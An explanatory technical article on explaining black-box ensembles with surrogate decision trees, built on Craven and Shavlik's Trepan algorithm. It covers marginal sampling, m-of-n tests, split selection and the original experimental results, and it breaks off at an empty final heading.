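# Explaining a black-box ensemble with a surrogate model fitted to synthetic data drawn from feature marginals

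## The problem and the procedure in outline

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the predictions of a complicated one, so that people can read the simple model instead. Surrogates are most useful for ensembles, which use a fixed rule to combine the outputs of separately trained models into one prediction. An ensemble usually predicts better than a single model of the same kind, but how it reaches a given prediction is very hard to follow. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described one way to build a surrogate, an algorithm called Trepan. It creates new input rows by drawing each feature from that feature's own distribution, labels the rows with the complicated model, and fits a small decision tree to the labels. Craven and Shavlik wrote Trepan to explain neural networks, but the same steps work on an ensemble.

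### Why one tree is readable and a vote is not

Suppose a hospital wants to predict heart disease. Each patient is a row of data, measurements such as cholesterol are the features, and the class is either "disease" or "healthy". A decision tree is a branching chart of tests. A row enters at the top (the root), each test sends it down one branch, and the leaf where it stops gives the class. If the first test is whether the patient's resting ECG is abnormal, and the second, for everyone else, is whether cholesterol exceeds 240, then the whole tree amounts to three if-then rules:

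- If the ECG is abnormal, predict disease.
- If the ECG is normal and cholesterol is above 240, predict disease.
- If the ECG is normal and cholesterol is 240 or lower, predict healthy.

Every rule is a path from the root to a leaf, and every patient fits exactly one rule, so anyone who wants to know why a patient got a certain prediction can read that rule. Breiman (2001), who gave trees an A+ for interpretability, recalled showing Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials. One split separated District N from the others because of its long delays. He didn't comment on it, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known District N was slow.

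If we add two more trees, one that tests age and blood pressure and one that tests sex and maximum heart rate, and take a majority vote, three rules apply to each patient, one from each tree, and no single rule determines the prediction. To explain a two-to-one vote for disease, we have to look at combinations of leaves. Three trees with three leaves each have 27 combinations. A hundred such trees have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. Many of these combinations contain contradictory conditions (for example, cholesterol above 240 and below 200), but there are too many to sort by inspection.

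Ensembles of that size are ordinary. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) grew 50 trees, each on a sample of the training rows drawn with replacement, and combined their predictions by vote. This cut the error rate on unseen data by 6% to 77% compared with a single tree, depending on the data set, but he wrote that it lost the tree's simple and interpretable structure. A random forest varies the trees further by allowing each split to use only a random subset of the features (*Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, 2026). In Breiman's 2001 comparison, a forest misclassified 3.4% of printed letters, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

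In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from answers to the US General Social Survey. Their single tree takes four sentences to state and accounts for 28% of the variation in income among people it was not fitted to. An ensemble of 500 trees accounts for 55%, about twice as much. Each of its trees is up to six tests deep and can have 64 leaves, so a full statement of the ensemble takes up to 32,000 rules. This ensemble adds up its trees' outputs where a forest takes a vote or an average, but it is no easier to read.

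### Surrogate and oracle, fidelity and accuracy

With a surrogate, the hospital can keep the ensemble for its predictions and use the small tree only to explain them. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, calls the complicated model *g* and the input rows *X*. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm receives *X* and the model's own predictions, *g*(*X*), in place of the true outcomes, and returns a tree *h* such that *h*(*X*) ≈ *g*(*X*). Here *g* is the oracle, meaning the black-box model used to label any row it is given. Hall lists "proxy" and "shadow" model as synonyms for the surrogate, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the oracle a "teacher".

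A surrogate is described by two scores that are easy to confuse, fidelity and accuracy. Fidelity is the share of rows on which the surrogate and the oracle predict the same class. Accuracy is the share of rows on which a model predicts the true class. The two invented cases below, each with 100 patients and two classes, show how much the scores can differ.

| | Both right | Only oracle right | Only surrogate right | Both wrong | Fidelity | Surrogate's accuracy |
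|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 67 | 3 | 2 | 28 | 95% | 69% |
| Case B | 65 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 65% | 85% |

The surrogate in case A is better for explanation. It diagnoses poorly but describes the oracle very well, because it repeats nearly all of the oracle's mistakes. The surrogate in case B diagnoses more patients correctly than the oracle (85 against 80) but describes the oracle badly.

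Milder versions of both cases appear in Craven and Shavlik's results. On a heart-disease data set, the neural network was right on 84.5% of test rows and the extracted tree on 81.8%, with a fidelity of 94.1%. On promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the network scored 90.6% and the tree 87.6%, but fidelity was only 85.7%, so the tree matched the truth more often than it matched the network. With two classes, these three figures are enough to calculate the share of the network's errors that the tree repeated. It was about nine in ten for heart disease but only about four in ten for promoters. Someone who studied the promoter tree to learn why the network goes wrong would therefore mostly be looking at rules that give the right answer where the network doesn't.

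High fidelity is also limited as evidence. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen ways of making forests readable and warn that similar predictions do not imply similar decision structure. For example, if a data set records each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, a forest may rely on one column and the surrogate on the other, and the two will still agree on every patient. When the columns are merely correlated, the swap is harder to spot, and the surrogate then attributes the prediction to the wrong feature. Hall adds that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree represents the model, and advises always measuring the error.

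### The four steps

The procedure relies on the difference between marginal and joint distributions. A feature's marginal distribution is its distribution ignoring all other features. The joint distribution covers all the features together, including how they depend on one another. If 150 of 300 patients smoke and 150 have a chronic cough, those two counts give the marginals. The joint distribution also gives the number of patients who both smoke and have a chronic cough, which could be 75 or 140 with the same marginals.

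For the hospital's ensemble, the steps run as follows.

1. Estimate each feature's marginal distribution from the real patients. If 60 of the 300 have an abnormal ECG, the estimate for that feature is 20% abnormal and 80% normal. A numerical feature such as cholesterol gets a smooth curve over its range.
2. Draw synthetic rows. Pick an ECG result with a 20% chance of "abnormal", then pick a cholesterol value from the cholesterol curve without regard to the ECG, and continue until the row is complete. Repeat for as many rows as the budget allows.
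3. Have the oracle label them. Run every synthetic row through the ensemble and record the class that wins the vote.
4. Fit the readable model. Give the labelled rows to an algorithm that grows a small decision tree or builds a short list of if-then rules.

Step 2 uses only the marginals, so about a quarter of the synthetic patients will both smoke and cough, whatever the proportion is among real patients.

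The definition of a surrogate doesn't require synthetic rows. Hall's formula works on the real ones, and so does the plain version that Mairhöfer and colleagues call "oracle coaching", in which the surrogate trains on the forest's predictions for the data at hand. The argument for using synthetic rows comes from a weakness of decision trees that Craven describes in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996). A tree-learning algorithm chooses the first test using all the rows, then divides them between the branches and chooses each later test using only the rows that reach that point. Tests near the bottom therefore rest on very little data and are often poorly chosen.

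This happens quickly with the heart-disease data, which cover 303 patients. Testing on a tenth of them at a time leaves about 273 for training, and after three even splits, about 34 remain at each node (a point where the tree applies a test). The algorithm has to use the data from those 34 to choose which of 13 features to test next and at what threshold, and a different 34 might well have led to another test.

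An oracle removes the shortage because it can label any number of synthetic rows. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 rows before Trepan chose a split, so a node with 34 real patients would need at least 966 synthetic rows, all drawn to satisfy the tests higher up the tree. The labels are also less noisy than real outcomes, because a trained ensemble always gives identical rows the same class, whereas two patients with identical measurements may fare differently. The extra rows add information about the ensemble, which the surrogate has to describe, but not about heart disease.

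Synthetic rows are unnecessary when the analyst already has plenty of unlabelled real data. Craven points out that molecular biologists have large stores of DNA sequence that nobody has yet characterised. Ordinary training can't use these sequences because it needs their true classes, but an oracle can label them. Synthetic rows are for the more common situation in which the analyst has a few hundred or a few thousand real rows and no prospect of more.

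### From searching inside a network to querying it

Earlier attempts to turn neural networks into rules mostly worked from the network's internals. A network consists of layers of simple units, which multiply their inputs by numerical weights, add up the results and pass them on. Craven illustrates this approach with a network of one unit. Its inputs are five yes-or-no features with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs "yes" when the weights of the features that are present add up to more than 9. The weights are enough to work out rules for this network. For example, if the first two features are present and the fifth is absent, the sum is at least 10 whatever the others are, so those three conditions make a valid rule for "yes".

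Larger networks are harder to explain. Some methods took the units one at a time, wrote rules for each and chained the rules together. This works if each unit is either on or off, but Craven objected that units in trained networks often use values in between. The rule sets also grow with the network, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated. Other methods searched through possible rules from inputs to outputs and tested each candidate by tracing its effect through the layers. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 3<sup>*n*</sup> candidates, because each feature can appear in a rule, appear negated or be left out. That makes 59,049 for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Researchers kept the search manageable by capping the number of conditions in a rule, but at least one such method could then accept rules that were too general to be true of the network. Many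 of the methods also required a special network design or a special way of training. Craven thought this was a mistake, because the network that needs explaining is the one that predicts best, and that may be an ordinary one.

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. The learning algorithm tries to learn the function that the network computes and, unlike ordinary learners, can query the network. In each query, called a membership query in learning theory, the algorithm submits a complete row and the network returns a class. Trepan uses these queries to replace the true classes of the training rows with the network's own, and to label the synthetic rows. It takes no other information from the network.

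Trepan doesn't use the network's weights, so the network's design and training make no difference, and the oracle need not be a neural network. Craven and Shavlik noted that Trepan could extract trees from other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which assign a row to the class of the most similar stored examples. Craven's thesis lists ensembles among the models that are "often quite opaque" and applies Trepan to ensembles of neural networks. The drawback of this generality is that the extracted tree can reflect only how the oracle responds to the rows it is given. If the sampler, which generates the rows, seldom produces a certain kind of patient, the tree has little basis for describing the ensemble's predictions for such patients.

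## Drawing synthetic rows one feature at a time

The plain version of the sampler consists of two nested loops, one over rows and one over features.

```
repeat until there are enough rows:
    for each feature:
        draw a value from that feature's marginal distribution
    label the finished row with the oracle
```

Each feature is drawn independently, so the order doesn't matter. The sampler also needs little data. With thirteen yes-or-no features, 300 real patients are enough to estimate the thirteen percentages it uses, but not how common each of the 8,192 possible combinations is. RDocumentation's *generateSyntheticClass* describes the same sampler in an R package for random forests. The package uses the synthetic rows differently, as a second class that the forest learns to tell from the real rows.

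An even simpler sampler would use only each feature's range and draw every value with equal probability. Craven thought this reasonable for someone who wants the surrogate to match the oracle equally well across all possible inputs. But a small tree often can't do that, so Trepan concentrates on inputs that are likely to occur. Suppose cholesterol runs from 100 to 550 and only 2% of patients are above 400. Uniform sampling would put a third of the synthetic patients above 400, compared with about 2% when sampling from the marginal.

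### Ways to draw a single value

Craven and Shavlik used frequency counts for categorical features, such as an ECG result, and kernel density estimates for continuous features. Two common alternatives are resampling a column and shuffling it. The table compares them on an invented column of five cholesterol readings: 180, 200, 200, 240 and 310.

| Method | Five possible draws | Values it can produce |
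|---|---|---|
| Frequency counts | 200, 310, 200, 180, 200 | Observed values only |
| Resampling with replacement | 200, 310, 200, 180, 200 | Observed values only |
| Shuffling | 240, 200, 180, 310, 200 | Observed values, each exactly as often as in the data |
| Kernel density estimate | 207, 322, 168, 191, 246 | Any value near an observed one |

The first two methods draw from the same distribution. With frequency counts, the analyst records that 200 makes up 40% of the column and each of the other three values 20%, then draws with those probabilities. With resampling, the analyst picks one of the five patients at random and copies the reading, which gives the same probabilities without any counting. The analyst needs to pick a new patient for each feature, because copying every feature from the same patient would only reproduce real rows.

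Shuffling puts each column into a random order, independently of the others. If 60 of 300 real patients have an abnormal ECG, exactly 60 of the 300 shuffled rows do too. With resampling, the number is usually between about 46 and 74. The share with an abnormal ECG varies less in larger samples, and among 10,000 resampled rows it will usually be within one percentage point of 20%. Shuffling is less convenient when the analyst wants only rows of a certain kind, because it produces a whole table at a time.

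None of these three methods can produce a cholesterol reading of 220 from the five patients above. How much this matters depends on the oracle. Tree-learning algorithms normally place a threshold between two values in the training rows, so every threshold in a forest has observed values on both sides. A neural network's output can change anywhere between 200 and 240, and a surrogate fitted only to observed values can't locate the change within that gap.

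A kernel density estimate fills the gaps. It places a small bell curve (the kernel) over each observed value and averages the curves. If the observed values of a feature are μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*m*</sub>, the estimated density at *x* is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [1/(σ√(2π))] exp(−(*x* − μ<sub>*j*</sub>)² / (2σ²))

where σ is the width of each bell curve. Trepan sets σ = 1/√*m*, so four times as much data halves the width. (Craven's thesis prints the exponent as −((*x* − μ<sub>*j*</sub>)/2σ)², but then the area under the curve is √2 and not 1, as a probability density requires.) Drawing from the estimate is easy: pick an observed value at random, then add random noise from a bell curve of width σ. In other words, it is resampling with some noise added.

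The width 1/√*m* makes sense only for features on a common scale, such as 0 to 1. For 273 patients, it is about 0.06. If cholesterol stayed in its usual units, this width would leave 273 separate spikes, and the result would hardly differ from resampling. If the analyst first rescales a 400-unit cholesterol range to 0–1, the width corresponds to about 24 units, which gives a smooth curve.

Smoothing can produce impossible values. If a feature counts previous heart attacks and the analyst treats it as continuous, the sampler will generate patients with 1.3 heart attacks, or with a negative number of them. Frequency counts work better for such features, even though the values are numbers.

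LIME, a tool that explains one prediction at a time, also draws the features of a table independently. For each feature, it picks by default one of four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training values. It then draws a value within that range from a truncated bell curve, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes.

### Rows that have to reach a given node

For the main experiments in his thesis, Craven raised Trepan's minimum from 1,000 rows per node to 10,000. At a node that few training rows reach, nearly all the rows are then synthetic, and each one must satisfy the tests at the nodes above.

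If each of those tests involves only one feature, the sampler can restrict each feature separately. For example, at the node for patients with a normal ECG and cholesterol above 240, it sets the ECG to "normal", draws cholesterol from the part of its curve above 240, and draws every other feature as before. For a continuous feature restricted to the range from *a* to *b*, the truncated density is the original density *f*(*x*) divided by the probability of that range under *f*, so that it integrates to 1. When a path tests the same feature several times, only the tightest limits matter, so "above 200" is redundant if the path also requires "above 240".

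Rejection sampling, an alternative to truncation, draws complete rows from the original marginals and discards those that fail a test on the path. Because the features are independent, truncation gives exactly the same distribution without discarding any rows. After five even splits, rejection sampling would keep only one row in 32.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) combines truncation with a richer model of the data. Its sampler models the training rows as a mixture of groups, each with its own bell curve for every feature. To draw a row for a node, it picks a group, giving more weight to those whose members are more likely to reach that node, and then draws each feature from that group's truncated curve. The features are independent within a group but not across the whole mixture, because patients in a group with high blood pressure may also tend to have high cholesterol.

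### Tests that combine several features

Truncation alone isn't enough for Trepan, because its trees also use m-of-n tests. Such a test holds when at least *m* of its *n* simple conditions hold. (This *m* is unrelated to the number of training values above.) For example, a patient might pass if at least two of these are true: age over 60, abnormal ECG, cholesterol above 240. The test doesn't specify which two, so there is no single set of limits for the sampler to apply.

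Trepan handles this with a routine called DrawInstance, which works as follows.

1. Truncate the marginals to fit all the single-feature tests on the path.
2. For an m-of-n test, calculate the probability of each condition under the truncated marginals. Pick one condition at random, with chances in proportion to these probabilities, and truncate that feature's marginal so that the condition holds. Repeat until *m* conditions are certain to hold.
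3. Draw each feature from what is left of its marginal.

For rows that must fail the test, step 2 instead makes *n* − *m* + 1 of the conditions false. For example, a patient fails the two-of-three test above when at least two conditions are false.

Craven illustrates the routine with two features. The first, *x*<sub>1</sub>, is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is true or false with equal probability. To reach the node, a row must have *x*<sub>1</sub> above 0.4, and must also have *x*<sub>1</sub> below 0.6, *x*<sub>2</sub> true, or both.

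After the first truncation, *x*<sub>1</sub> is uniform between 0.4 and 1, so it is below 0.6 with probability 1/3. The probability that *x*<sub>2</sub> is true is 1/2. DrawInstance therefore picks the first condition with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. If it picks the first, *x*<sub>1</sub> falls between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is still true with probability 1/2. If it picks the second, *x*<sub>2</sub> is true and *x*<sub>1</sub> can be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.

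A row that meets both conditions can arise either way, so its probability is 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 2/5. The table compares this with the correct probabilities, which come from taking the truncated marginals and removing only the rows that meet neither condition.

| Kind of row | DrawInstance | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> below 0.6, *x*<sub>2</sub> true | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> below 0.6, *x*<sub>2</sub> false | 1/5 | 1/4 |
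| *x*<sub>1</sub> above 0.6, *x*<sub>2</sub> true | 2/5 | 1/2 |

The example shows that DrawInstance produces too many rows that meet more conditions than the test requires. So, contrary to what Craven wrote, it doesn't draw from the joint distribution of the features given the constraints. When a test requires just one condition and each condition concerns a different feature, a row that meets *k* conditions is *k* times as likely as it should be, relative to a row that meets one.

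The error can be large enough to change a leaf's class. Suppose a test requires at least five of ten conditions, each of which holds independently for half of all patients, and the oracle predicts disease when at least seven hold. The oracle then predicts disease for 28% of the patients who pass the test. DrawInstance makes five conditions true and draws the other five at random, so at least seven hold in 81% of its rows. If the node has few real patients, Trepan will label it "disease" even though the oracle predicts that most patients who belong there are healthy.

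Rejection sampling would avoid the error. In Craven's example, the sampler would draw from the truncated marginals and discard the one-third of rows that meet neither condition. The discarded rows never go to the oracle, so they take little compute, but there can be many of them. If each of the ten conditions held for only 10% of patients, about one row in 600 would pass the five-of-ten test.

When the conditions are on different features, the sampler can also draw rows exactly without rejection. It goes through the conditions in turn and draws whether each one holds, using its probability given the earlier results and given that at least *m* must hold in total. It then draws each feature from the part of its marginal consistent with that result. For tests with very many conditions, Tarlow, Swersky and colleagues provide an algorithm that draws exact joint samples of *D* yes-or-no variables,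 whose probabilities depend on how many are "yes", in time proportional to *D* log² *D*.

Trepan also forbids a feature from appearing in more than one m-of-n test on the same path. Otherwise, a condition the sampler picks to satisfy one test could rule out a condition in another. For example, if it chooses "cholesterol below 200" for the first test, it can't use "cholesterol above 240" for the second. With many overlapping tests, finding any row that passes them all becomes a satisfiability problem, and no known method solves such problems efficiently in general. A surrogate tree that uses only single-feature tests needs neither DrawInstance nor this restriction.

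### Re-estimating the marginals at a node

So far, every synthetic row has come from global marginals, which the sampler estimates once from all the training rows. Craven's thesis adds local marginals, which Trepan estimates only from the training rows that reach a particular node.

In the earlier example, 150 of the 300 patients smoke and 150 have a chronic cough. If 140 do both, sampling from the global marginals still gives only half of the synthetic smokers a cough. If the tree first splits on smoking, sampling from the local marginals at the smokers' node gives 140 out of 150, or 93%, a cough, which is the correct rate. The split restores the link between smoking and coughing, but the sampler still draws the other features at that node independently of one another, so any link between, say, age and blood pressure among smokers is missing.

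Local marginals are estimated from less data than global ones, which can make them worse. With 34 patients at a node, Trepan's kernel width rises to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a feature's standard deviation among those patients is 0.20, it will be about 0.26 among the synthetic patients, nearly a third larger.

Trepan uses statistical tests to choose between the two. It compares the training rows at the node with those at the nearest node above that has its own marginals (at first, the root). It does this separately for each feature that no test on the path has constrained. For categorical features it uses a chi-squared test. If *A* rows reach the node and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> of them have value *i*, and the corresponding numbers at the higher node are *B* and *b*<sub>*i*</sub>, the statistic is

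χ² = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (√(*B*/*A*) *a*<sub>*i*</sub> − √(*A*/*B*) *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / (*a*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)

It is zero when the proportions are identical and grows as they move apart. For continuous features, Trepan uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. At every value *x*, this test compares the share of rows below *x* in one group with the share in the other, and its statistic is the largest difference.

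Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm. If 12 features don't really differ and Trepan tests each at the 10% level, the chance that at least one appears to differ is about 72%, assuming the tests are independent. Trepan therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall level by the number of tests. The overall level in the thesis experiments was 10%, so with 12 features each test would use 0.83%. For a feature with two values, χ² then has to exceed about 9.6. For the coughing smokers χ² is 82, so Trepan would switch to local marginals.

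At small nodes, a feature's distribution must differ greatly from its distribution at the root to trigger a switch to local marginals. If about half of 273 patients at the root have a cough and 34 patients reach the node, at least 27 or at most 7 of the 34 would need to have a cough. The test is also stricter than its stated significance level, because the patients at the node are among those at the root, and this overlap makes the two groups look more alike. However, a significant difference in one feature is enough for Trepan to replace the marginals of every feature, including those that the larger sample would have estimated better. Local marginals add little computing time, but they made almost no difference to fidelity in Craven's experiments.

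## Growing a decision tree from the oracle's labels

Trepan chooses its tests much as an ordinary tree-learning algorithm does, except that it never has to choose a test from only a few rows. Craven describes the procedure in his thesis as follows.

1. Replace the true class of each training row with the oracle's class.
2. Begin with a tree that consists of a single leaf, the root. If there are fewer training rows than a set minimum, draw synthetic rows to make up the difference and have the oracle label them.
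3. Among the open leaves, take the one where the tree disagrees with the oracle on the largest share of all rows, and choose a test for it.
4. Send the real rows down the two branches. Top up each new leaf to the minimum with synthetic rows that satisfy every test on the path.
5. Give each new leaf the class that most of its rows have. Close the leaf if the rows suggest that the oracle gives practically everything there the same class.
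6. Return to step 3 until no leaf is open or the tree reaches its size limit.
7. Wherever all the leaves below a node predict the same class, merge them into one leaf.

### Choosing a test

Trepan scores each possible test by its information gain, which measures how well the test separates the classes. The entropy of a node is −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of its rows in class *i*. Entropy is 0 bits if all the rows have the same class and 1 bit if they are split evenly between two classes. The gain of a test is the entropy of the node minus the average entropy of the branches, weighted by each branch's share of the rows.

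For a categorical feature, each candidate test checks whether the feature has a particular value. For a numerical feature, the candidate thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring values in the real rows at the node, and only where the oracle's class changes from one row to the next. Synthetic rows therefore help Trepan choose among thresholds but don't add any. If 34 real patients reach a node, cholesterol has at most 33 candidate thresholds there.

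Choosing the split with the highest gain favors features with many possible thresholds, because they have more chances to reach a high gain by luck. Mairhöfer and colleagues describe this bias in CART, a standard algorithm that, like Trepan, searches features and thresholds together. CTree, one of the alternatives they fitted to forests' predictions, uses a significance test to pick the feature before it looks for a threshold. Drawing more synthetic rows also reduces the bias, because gains due to luck shrink as the sample grows.

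Trepan starts with the best single-feature test and tries to improve it by adding conditions. It can add a condition and leave the required number *m* unchanged, which makes the test easier to pass, or add a condition and raise *m* by one, which makes it harder.

For example, suppose the oracle predicts disease when at least two of three conditions hold: age over 60, abnormal ECG, and cholesterol above 240. Suppose also that each condition holds in half of the synthetic rows, independently of the others. The table shows the search starting from "abnormal ECG".

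| Test | Rows that pass | Disease if passed | Disease if failed | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ECG | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| At least 1 of: abnormal ECG, high cholesterol | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.31 |
| At least 2 of: abnormal ECG, high cholesterol | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.31 |
| At least 2 of: abnormal ECG, high cholesterol, age over 60 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last test reproduces the oracle exactly. A tree of single-feature tests would need five internal nodes to do the same.

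At each round the search keeps the two best tests found so far, though Craven's reason for keeping two seems unfounded. Craven argues that "abnormal ECG" and "normal ECG" split the rows identically, and that a search starting from the wrong one could miss the best combination. But every m-of-n test has an equivalent built from the opposite conditions. A patient fails the two-of-three test above exactly when at least two of the opposite conditions hold, so a search from either starting point can reach the same split. The experiments don't show a clear benefit from keeping two tests either. When Craven kept only one in another tree learner that uses the same search, accuracy fell on five of six tasks, though never significantly, and rose significantly on the sixth.

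A long search can produce a long test that is hardly better than a short one. Trepan therefore adds a condition only if a chi-squared check finds that the new split divides the rows significantly differently from the old one. Afterwards it removes any condition whose removal doesn't reduce the gain. When Craven switched off the chi-squared check in the other tree learner, the trees contained more conditions on all six tasks and were less accurate on four. But the check becomes easier to pass as the number of rows grows, so it limits added conditions less with a minimum of 10,000 rows than with 1,000.

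### Which leaf to expand, and when to stop

Most tree-learning algorithms finish one branch before they start on the next. Trepan instead expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all rows that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity covers those rows only. Suppose 60% of rows reach leaf A, where fidelity is 90%, and 20% reach leaf B, where fidelity is 60%. Leaf A scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and leaf B scores 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so Trepan expands B first. Out of 1,000 rows, the tree gets 80 wrong at B and 60 at A. The score is the most that fidelity could rise if further tests put everything right at that leaf. It doesn't measure how easy that would be.

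When the data set is small, nearly all the rows behind these estimates are synthetic. Reach then mostly measures how often the sampler produces a given kind of patient, which may differ from how often the hospital sees that kind of patient.

The order matters because the tree may reach its size limit before Trepan has dealt with every leaf. Craven compared Trepan with a version that grows the tree one whole level at a time, and the two had nearly the same fidelity at equal sizes on all six tasks. Trepan's order still has a practical advantage, because the user can stop at any number of tests, whereas complete levels allow only 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

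To decide whether a leaf is pure enough to close, Trepan asks how many rows of one class it must see, with no exceptions, before it can conclude that at least a share 1 − *e* of all possible rows there belong to that class. It starts from a standard formula for the lower confidence limit of a proportion. If a share *p* of *N* rows belongs to the class, the limit is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*N*) − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

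where *z* depends on the significance level. When *p* = 1, the square root is *z*/(2*N*), the two terms with *z*²/(2*N*) cancel, and the limit becomes 1/(1 + *z*²/*N*). Setting this equal to 1 − *e* and solving for *N* gives

*N* = *z*²(1 − *e*)/*e*

For *e* = 0.05 at the 1% level, *z* is 2.326 and *N* is about 103. The formula is an approximation, and here it makes the rule a little stricter than it needs to be. If 5% of the possible rows belonged to another class, the chance of seeing 103 rows without one would be about 0.5%, which is below the 1% level.

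In the published experiments, each node has at least 1,000 rows before Trepan makes any decision. A leaf closes when all its rows have the same label. Even one exception in 10,000 rows keeps it open, so the limit on tree size is important. The thesis version also sets aside 10% of the training data, measures fidelity on it as the tree grows, and returns the tree with the highest fidelity.

Trepan's running time depends mainly on the search for m-of-n tests. Let *N* be the number of rows at a node, *F* the number of features and *v* the largest number of values a categorical feature can take. Scoring one test takes up to *NFv* steps, each round tries up to about *NF* additions, and there can be *Fv* rounds. The upper bound on running time is therefore proportional to *N*²*F*³*v*², so doubling the number of features can multiply the running time by eight. If Trepan uses only single-feature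 tests, the bound is proportional to *dN*²*F*, where *d* is the node's depth, and doubling the number of features only doubles it. Both bounds grow with the square of *N*, but this probably overstates how much synthetic rows slow the search, since they don't add thresholds to try.

### Results of the original experiments

Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan with two algorithms that learn trees from the true classes. C4.5, a widely used program, uses single-feature tests, and ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests. The 1996 paper covered four tasks, with at least 1,000 rows per node and at most 15 internal nodes. The thesis added two tasks, raised the limits to 10,000 rows and 31 internal nodes, and used an improved version of ID2-of-3.

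The new tasks were to predict how English words are stressed and to diagnose faults on telephone lines. The earlier protein-coding task was to recognise stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and the earlier voting task was to predict the party of members of Congress from their votes. Craven and Shavlik left out the vote on freezing physicians' fees to make the voting task harder. All the figures below are percentages, measured on rows held out from training.

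| Task | Trepan's rows per node | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1,000 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Heart disease | 10,000 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 96.0 |
| Promoters | 1,000 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Promoters | 10,000 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Protein coding | 1,000 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
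| Protein coding | 10,000 | 94.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Voting | 1,000 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 |
| Voting | 10,000 | 92.2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Word stress | 10,000 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 91.0 |
| Telephone faults | 10,000 | 65.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 89.3 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on every task except word stress. In the thesis, the advantage over both was statistically significant for heart disease, protein coding and telephone faults. ID2-of-3 did significantly better on word stress, which Craven attributes mostly to the size limit on Trepan's trees, since ID2-of-3's trees had 137 internal nodes on average. He chose tasks on which networks beat trees, because there is little reason to extract a tree otherwise. The results therefore don't show that training on an oracle's labels generally produces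 better trees.

Fidelity was higher in the thesis on all four shared tasks, but it is hard to say why, because Craven gave Trepan ten times as many rows per node and also changed the size limit, the measure of gain and the search for m-of-n tests. The new trees were also more complicated, as the next table shows. Each cell gives the average number of internal nodes, followed by the total number of conditions in their tests.

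| Task | C4.5 (thesis) | ID2-of-3 (thesis) | Trepan (1996) | Trepan (thesis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.5 / 15.5 | 13.0 / 37.2 | 11.8 / 20.8 | 10.7 / 24.4 |
| Promoters | 7.0 / 7.0 | 13.2 / 41.3 | 9.2 / 23.8 | 11.7 / 105.5 |
| Protein coding | 153.3 / 153.3 | 63.3 / 344.3 | 10.0 / 36.0 | 9.0 / 70.5 |
| Voting | 11.2 / 11.2 | 7.1 / 14.5 | 11.2 / 20.8 | 11.5 / 29.7 |
| Word stress | 87.8 / 87.8 | 137.0 / 258.0 | – | 26.2 / 68.8 |
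| Telephone faults | 35.0 / 35.0 | 215.0 / 475.5 | – | 9.5 / 26.3 |

(For ID2-of-3 on telephone faults, the thesis also prints 109.9 conditions, which is impossible for a tree with 215 tests.)

Craven argues that Trepan's trees are generally as easy to understand as the others. This is plausible for protein coding, where Trepan's tree has nine tests and C4.5's has 153. It is much less plausible for promoters, where Trepan's average test has nine conditions. C4.5 comes within 2.4 percentage points of Trepan's accuracy there with only seven tests, each on a single feature.

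Craven also ran Trepan without m-of-n tests. On most tasks, the resulting trees had lower fidelity than trees with m-of-n tests and the same number of internal nodes. The difference was largest on the promoters task, where one m-of-n test matched the network better than much larger trees of single-feature tests. Comparing trees by node count favours m-of-n tests, since a test with nine conditions counts as one node. The advantage could also be smaller when the oracle is a forest, because an m-of-n test works like a network unit that gives every input the same weight, while a forest's trees normally test one feature at a time.

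### An ensemble as the oracle

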